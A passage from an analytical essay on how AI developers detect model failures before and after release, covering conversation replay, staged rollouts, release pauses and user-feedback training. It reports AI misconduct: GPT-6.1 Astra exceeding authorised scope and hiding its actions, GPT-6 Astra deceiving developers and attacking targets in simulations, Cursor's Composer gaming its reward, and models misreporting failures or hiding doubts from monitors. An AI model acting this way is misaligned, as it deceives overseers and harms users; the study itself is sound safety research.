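The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 continued the sessions with simulated tools. To check the realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

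GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools' responses, so the judge may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself. A more useful check was to have GPT-5.4 continue its own old sessions. Its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions, roughly within the margin of error. OpenAI ran the same kind of simulation before releasing GPT-5.5 and found that it was more misaligned in most categories.

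These sessions were unusually easy to recreate because OpenAI owned the code and the researchers chose sessions for which they had all of it. A customer's project is harder to replay. To reproduce a failure like the Replit deletion, OpenAI would need the customer's files and information about which database the agent could reach, and many companies would refuse to share either.

### Public conversations as a substitute

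Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to the models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

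*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 appeared at similar rates in replayed WildChat conversations and in real use, a closer match than one might expect from such old data. An outsider could therefore have discovered the behavior without access to private conversations, but only once the model was available to outsiders.

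Individual forecasts can still be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered two further models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is not surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

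Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty got about three times worse.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share their users' chats with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in artificial scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Petri tests for much graver misbehaviour than everyday chats usually provoke. Sheahan and Carroll can't say whether everyday failures predict grave ones or whether Petri's overall score also mostly reflects everyday failures. GPT-5.4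 might also be lenient towards OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Whether developers still have to wait for users

Replaying past conversations can reveal common failures in familiar kinds of conversation before release. If OpenAI learns in advance that a new model will lie about its tools three times as often as the current one, it can fix the model before anyone is misled. Coverage depends mainly on computing power, because the developer can replay more conversations instead of paying people to think up more tests. But replaying can't detect several kinds of failure.

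The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user and the new model would continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. That may be true for most of their categories but not for harm that builds up over weeks. Replies that encourage emotional reliance became about 2.5 times as common with GPT-5.4, while the simulation had predicted a slight fall. Replies that reinforce delusions rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000, while the forecast was 3.1. Flaws in the simulation may explain these errors. However, users are least likely to report these harms, so a developer can't rely on complaints to correct the forecast.

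OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a hypothetical service that sends 10 million replies a day, a failure just below that limit would occur almost 50 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, but that works only if someone can guess which conversations are risky.

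Old conversations also can't contain uses that a new model makes possible. The four releases in the study followed each other within months and did much the same job, so the researchers warn that their results provide little evidence of how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. Some existing uses are missing too, because the ChatGPT study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not let OpenAI use their data.

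As with OpenAI's sycophancy scores, a faulty grader can make a wrong forecast look right, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release. This is a particular risk when grading whether a model states things it believes to be false, because the grader compares the answer with the model's written reasoning. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would seem to have become honest. This is a practical concern because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

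Finally, every forecast depends on an earlier release. A company launching its first chatbot has no conversations to replay, and the public substitute is weakest for agents, where new products are appearing fastest. Even a company with plenty of past conversations has to check its forecasts against live data, and OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to its other tests. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation ran before the release, but the researchers needed two weeks of real conversations to discover that its estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

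## Setting the pace of rollouts and releases

A developer can't predict all of a new model's failures, so it has to learn about some of them from users. It can still choose how many people try the model first, who they are, and how long to wait before giving more people access.

### Who goes first

| Step | What it can reveal | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in testing | Faults that keen users notice and can describe | Volunteers who know the model is new |
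| Trusted partners | Faults in demanding professional work, including security holes | The partners, and their customers, who may not know |
| A small random share of users | Differences from the old version among typical users | People who never chose to take part, some of them vulnerable |
| A growing share, with waits between steps | Failures that take days or weeks to appear | More people at each step |
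| Full release | Very rare failures and unexpected uses | All users and the people around them |

Volunteers who sign up to try an unfinished chatbot can explain what bothers them, which the people in GPT-4o's A/B test could not do with a thumbs-up. But these volunteers probably differ from the people the chatbot is most likely to harm. A random share of users resembles the whole user base, so it is much better for measuring how often something goes wrong.

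OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, starting with partners. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that it was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, and that businesses got it first so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), promised access for all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". This order gives defenders a head start on attackers, but a few days with corporate customers would reveal little about how the model treats someone in a mental health crisis.

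### How many conversations a developer needs

The calculations here and under the next heading are illustrative. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and gives a new version to 1% of its users, who have about 100,000 conversations a day with it. The 3/p rule for confirming a fix also applies here, so the developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure, which takes about three days, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

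That calculation holds only if the developer would have seen every failure. If the developer relies on complaints, and users report only one failure in 1,000, then 300,000 conversations without a complaint show only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The old version usually fails sometimes too, so the developer has to compare the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

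n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000, n is about 2.4 million, and the developer would expect roughly 24 failures in one group and 47 in the other. With 1% of users on the new version, this takes 24 days.

Grading errors make the comparison much harder. If a model grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations per 100,000, the developer has to detect a rise from 11 to 12 flags per 100,000, which takes about 18 million conversations per group, or half a year. Having people check the flags would be far easier, because 2.4 million conversations would produce fewer than 300 of them.

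A developer that tracks many behaviours at once will also see differences that aren't real. With 20 independent behaviours, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the new version is no different from the old. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but each test then needs more conversations.

### How much harm a slow start prevents

Giving a new version to 1% of users doesn't prevent 99% of the harm, because the developer has to see a certain number of cases before it notices anything. Suppose that a failure would cause c new cases a day under full release, that the developer gives the version to a share s of its users, and that it notices the problem after m cases have come to light. Each case takes T days to come to light, and the developer then needs d days to withdraw the version. The total number of cases is

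m + s × c × (T + d).

The table uses c = 100, m = 50 and d = 5. It compares a failure that appears immediately, such as a false claim to have saved a document, with a harm that takes eight weeks of use to develop.

| Share of users | Failure that shows at once | Harm that takes eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 550 cases, withdrawn after 5.5 days | 6,150 cases, withdrawn after about 62 days |
| 10% | 100 cases, withdrawn after 10 days | 660 cases, withdrawn after 66 days |
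| 1% | 55 cases, withdrawn after 55 days | 111 cases, withdrawn after 111 days |

For the quick failure, starting with 10% of users is worth the delay, since it prevents 450 cases and postpones the withdrawal by less than five days. Starting with 1% prevents only 45 more cases and takes another 45 days. For the slow harm, even the 1% rollout is worth considering, because it prevents about 6,000 cases and doesn't quite double the time.

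Adding users can't shorten the eight weeks. If a million people each use a chatbot for one day, the developer learns a lot about its first answers but nothing about how two months of daily use affects someone. To study that, the developer must keep each person on the same version throughout, which means assigning versions by user rather than by conversation. It can also keep a small random group on the old version for some months after a full release to continue the comparison, though that group misses any improvements.

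In practice, a company that releases a model every few weeks will rarely wait that long.

### Evidence that arrives after the next release

The table lists some of OpenAI's releases and what people later learned about them.

| Release | Later finding | When the public learned of it | What OpenAI had released by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 24 April 2025 | It flattered users | Within days | Nothing newer |
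| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Half its replies in a hard test of emotional reliance broke OpenAI's guidelines | 27 October, after 81 days | An updated GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | It encouraged emotional reliance about 2.5 times as often as GPT-5.2 | July, after about four months | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | OpenAI had published wrong scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health | 22 September, after 19 days | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, about the same day |
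| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | In simulations, it attacked outside targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models | 28 September, after 25 days | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |

OpenAI knew some of this before the public did. For example, it must have tested the August version of GPT-5 before publishing the score. The HealthBench scores were wrong because OpenAI had misconfigured the evaluation, so that delay had nothing to do with users. The last finding came from the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester. Only the first row shows ordinary users exposing a fault while the faulty version was still the newest.

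If a failure takes S days to surface and a developer releases a new version every G days, about S/G newer versions will be out by then. With monthly releases, a harm that takes four months to surface will appear after about four newer versions are out. The finding may still apply to the newest version, because successive versions often have much in common, but researchers have to test whether it does. If a person used all of the versions, researchers will also have trouble identifying which one caused the harm.

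A company can also put an old model to new uses in the meantime. On 29 September, a day after the UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

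Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised and the other of whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model used outside tools and services in ways its task didn't call for, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. These faults are especially dangerous together, because a user who gets a false report may not discover an unauthorised action until the damage is done. People expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so users would probably have checked it less.

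In this case the warning came before release, unlike with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. By 2026 OpenAI had tests for the behaviour, and managers were willing to stop a launch over the results.

The decision limits what researchers can learn, though. If a developer releases only the models that pass a test, it never learns how the ones that failed would have behaved with real users, so it can't tell how many of those failures were false alarms. OpenAI could learn part of the answer by letting its employees use the model, if it allows this, but they are a small group with unusual work.

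Passing would not have proved much either if the standard was to do no worse than GPT-6 Astra. In the UK institute's simulations, that model created fake identities to deceive developers, delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but a researcher at the institute said it also attacked targets it had described as real.

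In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes these tests and approves of OpenAI's decision, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Some users immediately promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor might take advantage of the delay. OpenAI will build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. Jackson points out that outsiders have to rely on the company's assurance that it will do this safely.

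### Proposals for longer waits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law for frontier AI companies whose principles include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

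The speed limit would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait.

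Anthropic has also taken steps that cost it more:

- It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, get better. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that some launches slipped as a result.
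- It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

A good argument for a minimum wait between releases is that it limits how many versions come out before anyone notices a harm (S/G), by keeping the time between releases (G) from getting too short. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that help halved the time between releases, while delusion or dependence still took as long to develop in a user, twice as many versions would be out before anyone noticed the harm.

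A longer wait can reveal more. Fourteen days would have been enough to expose GPT-4o's flattery, but not to receive the UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra. Sixty days would have been just enough for OpenAI to connect the first odd behaviour of its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, which took about eight weeks.

Waiting also reveals little about real use if nobody outside the company is using the model, and Amodei's rule doesn't require outside use. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) therefore proposes amending the rule so that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes the reasoning that releasing a powerful model is risky, but less risky than letting it build the next one, so a company should take the smaller risk first and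 shouldn't use a model for AI research if it doesn't trust the model enough to release it.

The proposal responds to an existing gap between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton found that between February and September 2026, the models available to Anthropic's employees were on average about 5 points ahead of those available to the public on an index of capabilities. Patel expects such gaps to grow, because each public release risks a backlash and companies may come to earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by serving customers. Patel cites an investor's estimate, from a leaked letter, that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

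AdamYedidia supports the amendment but doubts that 90 days without incident would show that a model is safe to use for AI research, and that doubt seems right. At 10 million conversations a day, the public would have 900 million conversations in that time, enough to measure quite rare failures on the tasks people request. But customers don't ask a chatbot to train its successor, so their conversations provide little evidence about how it would do that. For failures that occur in ordinary use, like GPT-4o's flattery or a coding agent's deletions, 90 days of public use would be far more informative than 90 days of use inside the company.

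### Objections to waiting

Some critics think the proposed waits are far too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but this rule alone wouldn't provide that much time. The estimates depend on the forecasters' assumptions, though the reason the delays are short doesn't depend on their exact numbers.

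Eli Lifland, a member of the same group, believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours pausing AI research and then trying to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, returns to his earlier comparison of AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car. He says that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

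Competition pushes companies to release sooner. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the less careful company's model then reaches more people. This is a strong objection to voluntary waits. A law that binds every competitor would weaken it, though an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Some researchers also suspect the motives behind calls for delay. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw a business strategy when Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, days after it had confidentially filed to go public.

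Waiting can also reduce what developers learn. While Anthropic holds back its newest models, the public can't find their faults, and evidence from older, released models becomes less relevant as the gap between public and internal models widens. Releasing a model to a small random group of users would provide some of the missing evidence, but it isn't suitable for every danger. If a model might help someone build a weapon, one malicious user in the group may be enough to cause a disaster, so the developer has good reason to keep the model in-house until its safeguards work.

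Delaying a new model also prolongs the everyday harms caused by the old one. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o when it came out in August 2025. If OpenAI had held it back for 90 days, ChatGPT's users would have had GPT-4o until November.

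## Checking whether capabilities research also waits for users

Much capabilities research relies on offline scores. Andrej Karpathy's agent, for example, could judge each change to a training script after five minutes. But a company that sells a coding agent also wants to know whether programmers get more done with it, which a short training run can't measure. If the company has to find out from its users, its capabilities research also depends on signals that arrive after release.

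### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, programmers complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. Anthropic wanted quicker or shorter responses, so the changes count as capabilities work if the term includes doing the same things with fewer resources.

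| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks less by default before it answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| The software deletes old reasoning when a user returns to an idle session | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| The system prompt limits how much Claude writes | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, less thinking made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints it restored the old one. Anthropic could correctly predict a loss of quality from its tests, but not how much quality customers would give up for speed.

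The second change contained a bug. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions resumed after a break, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

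The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and, in most cases, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regressions.

### How the causes hid one another

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different sessions at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Going by the dates, only the first two changes were active together, for 12 days, and between 10 and 16 April none was active. Anthropic then introduced the new system prompt on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a disappointed user couldn't easily tell which had caused the problem.

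A fault that affects few sessions is also hard to see in an average. Suppose the bug affects 5% of sessions and lowers Claude's success rate in them from 80% to 60%. Across all sessions, the rate falls only from 80% to 79%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual significance level, engineers need about 26,000 sessions from before the change and the same number from after it. If they know to look only at resumed sessions, they need about 80 from before and 80 from after.

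To find the third fault, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each removal (ablation). Anthropic also ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction immediately.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If a hypothetical model solves 70% of tasks before a change and 67% after it, a comparison with 500 tasks for each version will detect the difference only about one time in six. Running each task several times would help but cost more.

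Anthropic says that feedback and reproducible examples from users ultimately enabled it to find and fix the problems. Some of these users did much of the analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before studying it. Few people harmed by a chatbot could produce evidence like that.

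Still, the companies may not have needed users for all three discoveries. Anthropic could have run the broader evaluations before it released the new prompt, just as OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic hadn't yet released Opus 4.7 when the bug went out, and the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would flag sound code.

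Anthropic's remedies resemble the ones safety researchers want. More of its staff will use the same version as customers, and the company will run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt. For changes that might make Claude less intelligent, it will add gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which it watches a change for a while before going further.

### What benchmark scores leave out

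A capabilities researcher who relies on benchmarks can also overestimate how useful a model is. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, gives a model a reported problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 solutions by AI models without telling them who had written each one.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a sample of human solutions that the projects had adopted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests.

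The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise the work after a review. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also be too strict, because programmers often wrote them to check one particular solution. That was uncommon in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had a solution that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

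Newer models still struggle with less tidy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and the staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index fell short of the standard for employees.

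Despite these gaps, capabilities researchers can learn how useful a model is without releasing it. METR and Epoch did this by having experts look at the work. Expert review is slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, but a developer can arrange it before release. In safety research, experts can judge a chatbot's reply to a delusional user in the same way, but they can't see how the reply will affect the user over the following months.

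### Whether AI saves people time

Measuring how much a model helps its users is harder. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, even though the best models at the time could solve roughly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

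METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten programmers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore became less able to measure AI's effect on speed as the tools got better.

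METR has since tried a design in which everyone has AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is good evidence of progress on tasks like this one, where anyone can score the result immediately by timing the script.

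Asking people is quicker than running a trial, but less reliable. The programmers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Part of the difference may come from tasks that people wouldn't have bothered with before. A researcher might build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs it.

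Outside the laboratory, gains shrink further before they reach a finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found one reason in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. An AI developer could learn about such effects only from customers who had used its agent for some time.

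### Training on what users do

Some capabilities researchers use live feedback so quickly that waiting for users hardly slows them down. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trains Tab on whether people accept its suggestions.

In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

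0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. To improve the model, the training system estimates how a small change in its internal numbers θ would alter the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the current state of the code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

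The average E covers suggestions by the current version of the model. After each update, the old data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect fresh data. It can do this in 1.5 to 2 hours because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million every hour and a half. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and programmers benefited by having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

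Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that does whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect responses, update the model, test it for regressions and release it in about five hours. In A/B tests, edits by the improved version stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. One reason to train on real users is that they are much harder to simulate than a computer.

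Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because people trying to finish their work notice when it doesn't help. That is true of many coding faults. But Cursor found the second trick by monitoring how often the model edited code, and an edit with a security hole can stay in a project for months before anyone notices the hole. Fast feedback helps only if the reward measures the right thing. OpenAI also had plenty of immediate feedback on GPT-4o, but the thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

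### Whether longer tasks will slow capabilities research

Capabilities research may slow somewhat as models improve. To tell whether one model is better than another, researchers have to test both on tasks the weaker one can't reliably finish. If models can do almost anything that takes them a few hours, these tasks may have to last days or weeks. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days. If each had needed a week-long test before the next could start, they would have taken more than 13 years. Researchers could run many tests at once, but then they couldn't use the result of one experiment to choose the next.

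There are already signs of this problem. By February 2026, models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set of tasks that METR (2026) uses to measure the length of tasks they can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Feedback from users may slow down too. Composer usually gets a response within an hour, but Cursor expects people to check on future agents only every few hours or less often. A programmer quoted by InfoQ said of Claude Code that a drop in quality is obvious to someone watching, but may go unnoticed for several tasks in automated work.

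Safety researchers would lose less from this, because many of their tests are already short. They can check in a minute whether a chatbot endorses a delusion. They use quicker, indirect tests for the most serious long-term question, whether a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough to take control, because a direct test would be too dangerous.

But several parts of capabilities research don't need long tasks. During pre-training, researchers can measure at any time how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Work on efficiency can be equally quick to measure, because researchers keep the model's abilities the same and record how much time or money it needs. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based largely on how well it sped up the training of a small language model.

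This reply is strong for changes that leave a model's output unchanged, but weaker for changes that might also affect quality, as all three changes to Claude Code did. Anthropic could measure the faster responses immediately, but it needed weeks and many complaints to establish the resulting loss of quality.

How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how long it takes to test a model on it. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. Better models may therefore keep some tests short even as the tasks get harder. Longer tasks will probably slow agent research the most and have little effect on pre-training and efficiency research.

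The limits of quick measurement also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

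### Which kinds of work have to wait

The waits in this table are rough judgements based on the cases so far. They leave out the time it takes to train a model and fix a fault.

| Kind of work | Best evidence of success | Typical wait for users |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Prediction of unseen text | None |
| Efficiency, with identical output | Time and cost | None |
| Code suggestions | Whether people accept them | Hours |
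| Efficiency, with a possible loss of quality | Broad tests, then complaints | Days to weeks |
| Making agents more useful at long tasks | Expert review, then customers' results | None for the review, months for the results |
| Reducing a known, common safety failure | An offline test, then a check in live use | Days |
| Preventing rare accidents with agents | Incidents and rebuilt environments | Weeks to months |
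| Preventing psychological harm | Users' health over time | Months |

The two fields have similar delays when a fault is common and users dislike it. Anthropic took 4 to 34 days to deal with its three changes to Claude Code, and OpenAI took about five days to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

Safety researchers need far more data when a failure is rare. Suppose 10% of users' replies to a coding agent are dissatisfied, and an update reduces this share by 3%, to 9.7%. A developer needs about 155,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If a harmful response occurs once in 10,000 messages and an update makes it 3% less common, the developer needs about 172 million messages from each version. At 10 million messages a day, collecting enough messages for both versions takes about 45 minutes for the dissatisfied replies and about five weeks for the harmful responses.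 A larger service would collect them faster, but people would still have to check that the grader's errors hadn't changed in the meantime.

Delayed harm can slow capabilities research as well as safety research. Badly written code, for example, may cause trouble only when someone has to change it a year later. But capabilities researchers can make a lot of progress in the meantime with quicker measures, such as whether the program works. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people lonelier has no early measure that is nearly as good.

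Users' approval is also more useful to capabilities researchers than to safety researchers. Programmers were annoyed when Claude Code became forgetful, and their complaints pushed Anthropic to improve the product. The people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs often enjoyed the conversations that harmed them, so training a model on their approval would make the problem worse.

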